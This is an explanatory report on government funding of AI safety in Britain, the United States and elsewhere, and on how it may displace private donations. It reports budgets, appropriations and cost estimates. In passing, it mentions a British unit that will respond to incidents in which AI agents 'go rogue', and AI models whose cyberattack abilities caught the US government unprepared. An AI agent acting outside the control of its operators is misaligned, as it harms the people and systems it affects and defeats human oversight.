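# Government funding of AI safety and its effect on private donations

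## What counts as AI safety funding and what it means to displace a donor

AI safety funding is money for testing, researching or overseeing AI systems in order to prevent serious harm. Money for building AI, or for helping firms and public services adopt it, does not count. Until 2023, private donors funded most safety work outside AI companies. Since then, national governments have set up testing bodies and begun to pay for research. This leaves donors wondering whether their money still does as much good. To answer that, they first need to know how much governments spend, and published figures for the same budget can differ several times over.

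### Who pays

AI companies mainly fund their own safety teams. Open Signal's *Signal Map*, an undated overview of the field, lists these teams alongside government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres. Private donors fund independent research groups, training for people entering the field, and policy work. Governments fund public bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers and, to a smaller extent, grants to outside researchers.

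Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest donor, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grantmakers. A typical recipient is the research group FAR.AI, which announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others had made commitments to it during 2025. The best-known government body is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It lists among its tasks testing leading systems before their public release and briefing policymakers on the findings. Its American counterpart, a testing centre inside the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center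 for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny.

These types of payer overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, is a nonprofit that Manifund lists as a donor, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### One budget, counted two ways

A narrow count of AI safety funding takes only work on severe risks from advanced AI. A wide count adds technical standards, cyber defence, biosecurity and the enforcement of AI rules. Britain's Budget of October 2026 shows how much turns on the choice. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the finance ministry put four items under the heading of AI security:

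| Item | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | £120m |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | – | £165m |
| National Cyber Shield | – | £60m |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | – | £70m |
| Total | £120m | £415m |

The wide total is about three and a half times the narrow one. It agrees with the figure of more than £415m for AI security in *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the trade body for British technology firms.

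Either count is defensible. The largest part of the biosecurity money, £100m, will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory will not test or oversee AI, and it would be useful in a natural outbreak even if no AI model ever helped anyone make a pathogen. But someone whose main fear is that AI will help people make pathogens has good reason to value early detection. The division between the counts is also imprecise. HM Treasury expects AISI to spend part of its £120m on developing technical standards, so the narrow count already includes something that belongs in the wide one.

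The narrow count could also include £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. The unit appears in *Budget comments*, an account of the same Budget in the trade magazine Professional Security, but not in techUK's list of highlights. Its work is AI oversight in a fairly strict sense, and counting it brings the narrow total to £160m. Professional Security also mentions £154m to strengthen cyber defences, but that sum may well include the £60m and £70m in the table, so adding all three would risk counting the same money twice.

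Press reports mostly used larger totals. Collins (2026), in the Reuters story *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, gave a total of around £600m, which the text described more cautiously than the headline, as "largely geared towards" threats from AI. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700m for AI safety and British technology firms together. That includes £140m for backing British AI companies and over £120m for spreading the technology's economic benefits, neither of which is safety funding on any count. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, presented the AISI money, the biosecurity laboratory and the cyber tools all as AI safety funding. Counting the full £700m as safety funding would give a total nearly six times the narrow count.

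Totals for private giving have the same problem. Manifund's table lists $1 billion in expected AI safety donations from Coefficient for 2026, but its fuller profile describes that money as an allocation to catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers defence against biological and cyber threats, in addition to the safety of models. Public funding will look small next to private giving if the government total uses a narrower definition than the donor total, and large if it uses a wider one.

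A funding figure also needs a time period. HM Treasury promised £10m *per year* for studying how AI will change jobs, but in its line on AISI it did not say how many years the £120m covers. Annual funding would be £120m if the money were spent within one year, or £30m if it were spread over four.

### From announcement to money spent

HM Treasury announced on October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget, that the government intended to spend the £120m. After an announcement, the next stage in Britain is a plan, which sets Departmental Expenditure Limits on how much each department may spend in each coming year. HM Treasury's *Public spending statistics* (2026) describes these limits as firm plans for three or four years. A department can spend less than its limit, so the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, makes its own forecast of how much departments will spend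 relative to their limits.

Outturn is the amount a department actually spent. HM Treasury's May 2026 release gives outturn for 2020-21 to 2024-25, so the record ends well before any money announced in October 2026. The Treasury's annual volume on public expenditure can be used to compare what was promised with what was spent, because it prints plans alongside outturn, according to the guidance to the *Public spending statistics*.

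The United States divides the process differently, and its terms are easier to misread. An authorization is a law that permits spending, often up to a stated level. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. Saturno (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that an authorization by itself funds nothing. Any sum it names is a recommendation to the legislators who write the spending bills and, under House and Senate rules, a procedural ceiling on what they may provide.

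The requirement for an authorization comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, so Congress can appropriate money for a purpose it never authorized. Saturno quotes the Government Accountability Office as saying that such an appropriation in effect "carries its own authorization". An agency can also have an authorization but no money.

In June 2026, for example, the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both chambers must still pass the bill before it can become law, and a separate appropriations law must then provide the money. Even an appropriation only allows an agency to commit money and make payments, and doesn't show that the agency has done so.

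### Money that stays in government and money that leaves it

Even when a government has spent the money, it matters to donors where it went. AISI divides its research between work by its own staff and more than £15m in grants. Only the grants reach universities and nonprofits of the kind that donors support. A civil servant who tests models may do work that a nonprofit would otherwise do, but the civil servant's salary does not appear in the nonprofit's accounts.

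Some grant programmes are co-funded, meaning they mix public and private money. One is AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. The government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the total as over £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Manifund also lists Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and a donor fund called the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers. If one tally counts the whole £27m as government spending and another counts each backer's share as company or donor money, adding the two counts those shares twice. Manifund gives a similar warning about its own table, because some donors in it give to other donors in it.

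### Why safety work attracts too little money

Economists generally expect too little spending on public goods, which are things that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can stop others from using. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and argue that the safety of advanced AI may be another. A published method for detecting whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability would qualify, because any developer could use it without leaving less for others.

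If such a method costs £10m to develop and is worth £3m to each of ten developers, its total benefit is £30m, but no single developer has a reason to pay for it. Each would rather free-ride by letting somebody else pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply the argument to countries as well as companies, since a government that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while the rest of the world shares the benefit. They also note an exception, which goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, that an actor with enough at stake will pay regardless of what others do. For example, a state to which the method was worth £12m would fund it alone.

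Not all safety funding buys a public good in this sense. A company that repairs a fault in its own product keeps much of the benefit. Test results that stay inside a government are of little use to outside researchers, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American testing centre had stopped publishing its research. Where safety work is a public good, companies have had little reason to fund it, which has left a gap for donors to fill. But donors can free-ride too, since someone who gave only because nobody else would pay has less reason to give once a government does.

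### Three ways to displace a donor

Public money can displace a donor in three senses. The donor may give less in total. The donor may give as much as before but to different work, for example by switching from model testing to researcher training. Or the donor may give exactly as before but achieve less, because public money has already paid for the best use of the donation. Records of giving can show the first effect and, if they are detailed enough, the second, but not the third.

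Crowding out is a fall in private giving caused by public spending on the same purpose, and crowding in is a rise in private giving caused by such spending. Suppose donors give £10m a year to groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and would keep giving that amount if the government spent nothing. If the government starts spending £4m a year on the same purpose and donors cut their giving to £8m as a result, it has crowded out £2m. If the new programme instead attracts attention and donors give £11m, it has crowded in £1m.

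Government funding crowds out donations when donors give less than they would have given without it, even if they give more than they did last year. If donors would have raised their giving from £10m to £13m without government funding but raised it only to £12m, the funding crowded out £1m. This matters for AI safety, where donations and government spending have both been rising.

The substitution rate is the amount of donor-funded work that one unit of public money replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (unit for unit). Suppose £3m of the government's £4m pays for tests that donors were already funding, and the other £1m pays for tests that no outside group could run because they require secret information. The substitution rate is then 3/4, or 0.75. The rate does not measure how donors respond. They might keep the £3m, spend it elsewhere, or continue to fund tests that the government now also runs.

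Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money does, given the spending already in place. If each possible test costs £1m and donors fund the most useful ones first, their £10m covers the ten best, and another £1m would buy the eleventh. Once the government takes over three of the ten, donors who still give £10m can pay for the eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth, and the next £1m buys only the fourteenth. The marginal value of a donation has fallen, although nobody has given less. Marginal value could also rise if the government obtained early access to unreleased models and shared it with outside groups, because each donor-funded test might then uncover more.

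People disagree about how far public money for AI safety displaces private donations, in any of these senses, and about what donors should do in response. Some think it will displace them, because governments can pay for the same work on a much larger scale. Others argue that public money makes donations worth more, because a small gift can influence or improve a large public programme. A third view is that donors will still be needed, because governments cannot or will not fund some of the work.

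## What Britain and other governments outside the United States have spent

In April 2023 the British government announced £100m for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. The taskforce became AISI seven months later. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its budget appears as a line in the department's plans. The figures cover a short period and have changed several times, and the growth rate depends heavily on the starting point.

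### AISI's budget from 2023 to 2030

The first two years are the hardest to reconstruct. The £100m was start-up money, not an annual budget. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum to Parliament on changes to that year's budget, recorded no research spending for AISI in 2024-25 (British financial years run from April to March), on the grounds that AISI began only at the start of 2025-26. Yet a government press release from the 2024 Budget, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, already reported on the institute's progress in testing advanced AI systems. The blank must therefore reflect bookkeeping, with AISI's earlier costs presumably recorded on another of the department's budget lines, so the apparent rise in its spending from nothing to £69m in a year is misleading.

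If DSIT spent the £100m evenly over the two years to March 2025, AISI's initial spending was £50m a year. New bodies usually take time to hire, so it probably spent less in the first year and more in the second.

Proper yearly figures begin with 2025-26. DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66m for that year in April 2025, describing the money as "continued investment". The later memorandum raised the figure to £69.0m. This is a budget rather than actual spending, and DSIT cautioned that its table of research spending was for context and was not a firm commitment.

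Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would receive £240m, as part of £2bn for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and adopting AI. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) divided the same £240m into £60m a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. The £66m for 2025-26 is separate.

A year before the latest Budget, the government was planning to cut AISI's annual funding by 9%, to £60m, and then hold it flat. DSIT said in a footnote that this would pay for "planned activity to maintain current operations". The department expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation, though, and planned to more than double the yearly budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science, from £184m to £400m. AISI's four-year total of £240m was about 0.4% of the £58.5bn that DSIT planned to spend on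 research over the same period.

According to DSIT's annual report for 2025-26 (DSIT, 2026), AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

DSIT also reserved the right to move money between years, reallocate it when a programme underspends, and cut disappointing work. It warned that actual spending might not match the published figures.

### What the extra £120 million does to the growth rate

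HM Treasury described the £120m of October 2026 as "additional", so it comes on top of the £240m. Neither the announcement nor the summaries by techUK and Professional Security state the period the money covers. The Treasury did state one for a smaller item, £23m over three years for research on AI's economic effects, and AISI's existing plan also has three years left after 2026-27. Spreading the £120m evenly over those three years is therefore a reasonable guess, but only a guess, so the table also shows the case in which AISI spends it all in 2027-28.

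| Financial year | Plan of October 2025 | Scenario A: even spread over three years | Scenario B: all in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| 2027-28 | £60m | £100m | £180m |
| 2028-29 | £60m | £100m | £60m |
| 2029-30 | £60m | £100m | £60m |
| Total | £240m | £360m | £360m |

The total rises by 50% in both scenarios if AISI spends the money by March 2030. The new total averages £90m a year, 36% more than the £66m first budgeted for 2025-26. The average would be the same even if some of the extra money arrived before April 2027.

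Growth between any two years is much less stable. The next table compares three starting points with the budget for 2029-30. "Cash" means the sums as stated, and "real" means adjusted for inflation, assumed to be 2% a year.

| Starting point | Plan of October 2025, cash | Plan of October 2025, real | Scenario A, cash | Scenario A, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £66m, first budget for 2025-26 | −9% | −16% | +52% | +40% |
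| £69m, revised budget for 2025-26 | −13% | −20% | +45% | +34% |
| £60m, plan for 2026-27 | 0% | −6% | +67% | +57% |

Scenario B ends in 2029-30 at the same figure as the old plan, so the first two columns of percentages also apply to it. Before then it reaches £180m, nearly three times the first budget for 2025-26. Measured from 2025-26, funding therefore rises sharply by 2027-28 but is lower by 2029-30.

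Under Scenario A, funding grows from the £66m base by about 11% a year in cash terms and 9% in real terms. Starting a year later, from £60m, raises those rates to 19% and 16%, because the planned cut in 2026-27 lowers the starting point. The £66m base is fairer because it does not count the reversal of a cut as growth, though someone arguing that public funding is surging would naturally choose the £60m one.

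The figures could change again when actual spending replaces the plan. If AISI spent 10% less than its revised budget in 2025-26, for example, it started from about £62m, and the cash increase to £100m is 61%, not 45%. Hiring difficulties could later make the increase smaller, because AISI can spend the full £100m planned for 2029-30 on testing and research only if it finds people to do the work.

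Industry was among those calling for the increase. techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the Budget and welcomed the result as a win. The sum is small compared with what AI companies spend. CNA reported that Anthropic alone had more than $12bn in operating expenses last year. At the exchange rate CNA used, £120m is about $161m, or a little over 1% of that.

### What a wide count adds

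The October measures CNA lists total £621m, of which AISI's £120m is less than a fifth. A broader count of safety spending would also include £295m for the biosecurity initiative, the National Cyber Shield and the centre for finding vulnerabilities.

The remaining £65m of the biosecurity initiative will strengthen biological surveillance and develop medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, which health agencies were funding long before language models became a concern. A narrow count leaves out the two cyber items as well, because, like the biosecurity laboratory, they use AI for defence and do not examine AI itself. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British networks. HM Treasury set aside £25m of the shield's £60m for a challenge fund to support British AI and cyber security firms, so the project is partly industrial policy. The vulnerability centre, at the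 National Cyber Security Centre, will use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

The vulnerability centre has the strongest case for inclusion. The Straits Times reported that, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A public body that found such flaws first would prevent harm from AI by getting the software repaired, but it would contribute little to judging whether a new model is safe to release. Its £70m therefore does not replace donations to model testing or alignment research.

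Two further items are difficult to classify. The Treasury gave £60m for a research procurement scheme that covers both AI security and assurance (checking that systems work as claimed) and health and social care, with no division of the money between them. techUK put the scheme at £80m. A broad count of AI safety spending could include part of this money, but any particular share would be arbitrary. Such a count could also include an earlier programme, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which received an initial £8.22m from the government, according to Sims in Security Matters magazine. The laboratory's partners include AISI, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the University of Oxford, but its stated purpose is cyber resilience and economic growth.

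OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. The credits are not public money, and they should not be counted as private donations either, because providing them may cost the companies much less than their face value.

### Grants to outside researchers

Apart from the co-funded Alignment Project, AISI has run two main grant programmes.

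The older programme, Systemic AI Safety Grants, began in 2024 with £8.5m. It supports research on how AI affects systems such as infrastructure and public services, and how to make them more resilient. The first round offered about 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or £4m in all.

The second is the Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gave its size as £5m, enough for at least 25 projects, since the limit is again £200,000 per project. The fund covers misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems, alignment and human oversight of autonomous systems. Private donors also fund these subjects, and a £200,000 grant would pay for a small team for about a year.

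Together the two programmes come to £13.5m, about 8% of the £166m that the government had promised AISI for the period to March 2026 (the original £100m plus the first budget for 2025-26). Some of the grant money may fall in later years, which would lower the share. Counting AISI's whole budget as new money for the research groups that donors support would overstate that funding roughly twelvefold.

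ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is larger than both, with £59m to develop AI systems whose behaviour can be checked against mathematical guarantees. Outside teams at universities and companies do most of the work. ARIA also supports many unrelated fields, so its total budget is not a measure of safety funding.

The £59m is also an announced total to be spent over several years. The changes listed in DSIT's memorandum imply that ARIA spent £31m on research across all its programmes in 2024-25. Even if all of that had gone to Safeguarded AI, the programme would have used only about half its money that year. The budget for 2025-26 was £184m, almost six times as large. If grants for AI safety grew in proportion, the main increase for outside researchers came then rather than when ARIA announced the programme.

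### Other governments

Most other countries have committed less or have published no separate figure. The sums below were stated when each body was set up or first funded. They do not show actual spending, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Body | Begun | Sum | Period | Budget stage | Share granted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m | Five years from 2024-25 | Federal budget | Part, through the research organisation CIFAR |
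| EU AI Office | 2024 | About €46.5m | Set-up period | Press figure | Unpublished |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Unpublished | – | – | Unpublished |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Unpublished | – | – | Unpublished |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | S$50m | From 2022 | Announcement, for the host centre | Unpublished |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | ₹204.6m | Five years from 2024 | Cabinet approval, for the wider programme | Part, through projects at universities |
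| France, INESIA | 2025 | Unpublished | – | – | Unpublished |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | Unpublished | – | – | Unpublished |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | A$29.9m | Not stated | Announcement | Unpublished |

A government that publishes no budget for its institute may still be spending money on it. Japan placed its institute inside a public agency for information technology, and South Korea placed its own inside a state research institute, so the host can cover salaries and office costs. France's INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cyber security agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a new legal entity. Much of its cost is the time of people already on those bodies' payrolls.

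Several of the published sums cover more than AI safety, so they are not directly comparable with AISI's. Singapore's S$50m went to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University two years before the centre became the country's AI safety institute, and the centre also works on privacy technology. India's figure is for the "safe and trusted" part of its national AI programme, which includes work on bias and detecting deepfakes. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's AI law on the developers of general-purpose models, which is oversight in the narrow sense, but it also promotes the use of AI in Europe.

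Even counted in full, the sums are modest. Canada's comes to C$10m a year. At the rate The Straits Times used to convert AISI's £120m, Singapore's entire S$50m is about £29m, less than half of what Britain budgeted for AISI in 2025-26 alone. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, called AISI the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced models. The published figures are consistent with that but cannot confirm it, because China's association is a network of universities and state-backed research institutes with no published budget for safety work. Knowing their spending could change the ranking, but it would be less likely to affect Western donors, since few of the groups they support could apply for the money.

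## What the United States Congress has appropriated and proposed

Congress has provided $10m a year for CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, since fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. Members of both parties want the centre to have more. Proposals range from $15m to $100m a year, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official NIST web page. Most of the budget documents still use the name CAISI.

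### Three years at $10 million

CAISI received $10m in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation has reduced what that money buys. The 2025 amount is probably weak evidence of what Congress thought of the centre. That year Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which carries earlier funding levels forward, instead of ordinary spending bills. The resolution held most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

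Congressional negotiators settled on new wording for fiscal 2026 in an agreement released in January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. The accompanying statement, as quoted by the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ, told NIST to spend "no less than" $55m on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10m on expanding its AI efforts through CAISI. Because the $10m was a maximum, NIST could have spent $55m on AI, with only $7m of it going to CAISI, and still complied.

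NIST's $1.85bn appropriation includes $55m for AI work, of which $10m is for CAISI, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories correctly state in a letter to House appropriators. CAISI's share is about half of one percent of NIST's budget. Because the $55m and $10m appear together, it is easy to credit CAISI with the full $55m, which overstates its appropriation by a factor of 5.5.

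Whether the other $45m counts as AI safety funding depends on how broadly the term is defined. A broad definition would include NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Much of the rest of NIST's wider AI work concerns measurement and standards that would be useful even if advanced AI posed no severe risk, so a narrow definition should include only CAISI's $10m.

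### The loan that makes it $15 million

Some sources give CAISI's 2026 budget as $15m because they include part of a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to have a larger budget, says the loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15m a year.

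The loan was for developing ways to evaluate AI models and to help federal agencies adopt AI securely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present mission. The Institute for Progress still counts it because the work overlaps with what CAISI now does, which seems fair.

But a loan adds less to public spending than an appropriation of the same size, because the agency must repay some or all of it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that from February 2024 agencies had to repay at least half of any new investment, and that since May 2025 the fund has given priority to projects that repay in full. If the 2024 rule applies to CAISI's loan, NIST must repay at least $5m, so the loan adds at most $5m to public spending on the centre. The repaid part only moves spending from later years to earlier ones.

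CAISI may also struggle to get a second loan. Congress put $1bn into the fund in 2021 but only $5m in fiscal 2026, and both chambers have proposed $5m again for 2027. Another $10m for CAISI would equal two years of appropriations at that level, and the fund serves the whole civilian government, although repayments from older projects also replenish it.

The loan helps to explain why comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. (Transformer is a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.) A later Associated Press report, published in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. At the exchange rate CNA used for the British announcement, AISI's £66m for 2025-26 is about $89m, or six times $15m. Its planned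 £60m for 2026-27 is about $80m, or eight times $10m. Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120m that Britain announced in October. If AISI's budget rises to £100m in 2027-28 and CAISI's stays at $10m, AISI's will be about 13 times as large.

### Bills that would permit more

No law specifically establishes CAISI. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would do so. The bill would authorize $20m a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120m in all, and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would keep the centre inside NIST for now but require a study of whether to move it.

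The committee approved the bill unanimously, but Obernolte himself called $20m "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100m a year, then withdrew it. He argued that the centre would have too many duties for the lower amount, but acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment.

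Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that a House rule kept the bill at $20m. They said the rule prevents such bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which for CAISI is $20m, and that it stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call and FedScoop instead report that Obernolte offered his amendment and withdrew it. In both accounts, the committee never voted on $100m. The $20m therefore shows what the sponsors could get through the committee, and is weak evidence of what lawmakers think the centre needs.

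At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not name a sum. His argument was about recruitment, since the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went much further in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would authorize $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors it would license, which would give it income from the industry it oversees on top of whatever Congress appropriates.

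The $100m would have to cover more work than CAISI does now. Under the draft, the centre would license the auditors and receive their reports, along with companies' reports of serious safety incidents, which would be due within 24 hours if lives were at risk. Running that system could take a good part of the money, leaving less for research and testing.

The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Transformer judged that this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

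### Where the $84 million estimate comes from

The most detailed public estimate of CAISI's funding needs, by the Institute for Progress, is up to $84m a year. The institute took the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre, sorted them into four groups and estimated the staff each group would require. It consulted people at leading AI evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as AISI.

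| Part of the estimate | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing expertise on advanced AI into government | $3.5m |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32m |
| Total | Up to $84m |

The four groups of tasks come to $52m. The Institute for Progress estimated that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a government salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover other running costs. If the $52m is all staff costs, it would pay for roughly 149 people. CAISI's current $10m would pay for about 28, with nothing left for computing.

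For the remaining $32m, the estimate assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, adds 10% for overhead, and then adds 10% of the running total for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Applied to 149 technical staff, these ratios give a total of $74m to $79m. This is close enough to $84m to show that the estimate is mainly headcount multiplied by cost per person. The gap may reflect leadership and other staff whom the ratios leave out.

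The figure therefore depends heavily on the headcount. The Action Plan recommends tasks to agencies but does not legally require them, and someone who thought half the tasks unnecessary would reach a much lower figure. The Institute for Progress also expects some of the work to shrink, because staff can run a set of tests for years once they have built it. But its allowance for computing, about $6m a year, looks low for a centre meant to test every important model repeatedly, since finding out what a model can do takes many trial runs with different tools and settings.

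The same document estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26m. It would run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Most of the official proposals are for less than that, including the $20m in the AI Security and Innovation Act. The White House's request of $27m for fiscal 2027 would just cover it.

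The document also calculates that the United States would spend $850m a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. This comparison is less useful. The cost of testing a model depends on the model and the tests, and hardly at all on the size of the government, so a larger country can more easily afford the work but does not need ten times as much of it.

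### Safety research at other agencies

Other federal agencies also fund research that could make AI safer, but the amount is hard to determine. Congress funds the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of American university science, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through broad research accounts with no separate line for AI safety. The same programme may fund a project on why models fail when given misleading data and another on making models faster. Calculating the total would require reading through the agencies' grants and judging whether each one counts as safety research.

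Large sums described as federal AI research can make safety funding look larger than it is. The largest is for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy-led effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5bn to it, and companies another $2.5bn, largely in computing and access to models. The agencies' share is more than 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation. But the mission's purpose is to use AI, so the money counts as safety funding only if a particular project tests or oversees AI systems.

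The National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data that began as a pilot in 2024, is harder to classify as safety funding. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 to advance Obernolte's bill to make it permanent. He says it will help researchers develop safe and trustworthy AI, and academics who study safety do need computing power that few universities can afford. But the resource is open to AI researchers of every kind, so only the part that safety projects use should count as safety funding. That part is support in kind and would not be recorded as a grant.

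The House's spending plans for NIST in fiscal 2027 include two smaller items. The first is up to $6m for standards for screening synthetic DNA orders, to help suppliers spot customers trying to make a pathogen. Like Britain's biosecurity laboratory, these standards belong only in a wide count. The second is a grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. It could help a government enforce rules on who may use the most powerful hardware, which is a kind of oversight, but it would also serve trade policy towards China. The House would fund these grants from CAISI's allocation.

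Kratsios told lawmakers in July that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If it does, safety researchers at universities will compete for less money, and more of that money may go to using AI for science.

CAISI's $10m is the only firm figure for federal funding of AI safety, narrowly defined. The true total is higher because some NSF and DARPA projects would also qualify, but anyone who quotes a much larger figure should be able to list the programmes it includes.

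### One dollar in fiscal 2027

CAISI already gets $10m. Fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, is an example of the long process required before any proposed increase can be spent.

The budget request that the White House sent to Congress in the spring of 2026 included $27m for CAISI, according to the Institute for Progress. Of this, $11m was base funding and $16m was for testing advanced models quickly, evaluating Chinese models and assessing AI progress in the United States and abroad. The White House drew up the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks caught much of the government unprepared. Congress can ignore such requests, and both chambers rejected one for $1.2bn for the Department of Energy's planned AI and quantum office.

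In principle, the next step is for Congress to authorize the additional funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do this, but neither chamber has passed it. Congress could still provide the money, since CAISI has already received three years of appropriations without such a law. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

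The appropriations committees matter more. In May, the House committee reported its spending bill for commerce, justice and science. The accompanying *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), which explains how agencies should use the money, includes "up to" $15m for CAISI. That keeps some of the increase in funding but is $12m less than the $27m requested.

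The increase to $15m would only bring CAISI back to what it had in fiscal 2026, because its loan ran out at the end of that year. The chip security grants must come out of the same $15m. If they took $3m, for example, CAISI would have $12m for everything else, a fifth less than in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee also tells NIST to write a framework for securing AI systems in federal agencies and guidance on the risks of open-source models, both within 180 days, but specifies no additional money for either.

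The same bill would cut NIST's total budget by $547m, or 30%, to $1.3bn. More than half of the cut falls on construction, but the account that pays for research would drop by a fifth, to $1bn. About $275m of the remaining $1bn is for outside projects that the committee has picked. NIST can top up CAISI's budget from the research account, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's managers have discretion over roughly 70% of that account. They would find it harder to spare money for AI testing while cutting other laboratories.

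The Senate Appropriations Committee published its own draft on November 12. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81bn for all the agencies in the bill and names AI among the fields of research the committee supports at NIST. By November 17, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether or when it would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The House and Senate must pass identical text, so CAISI's final sum depends on a negotiation between them.

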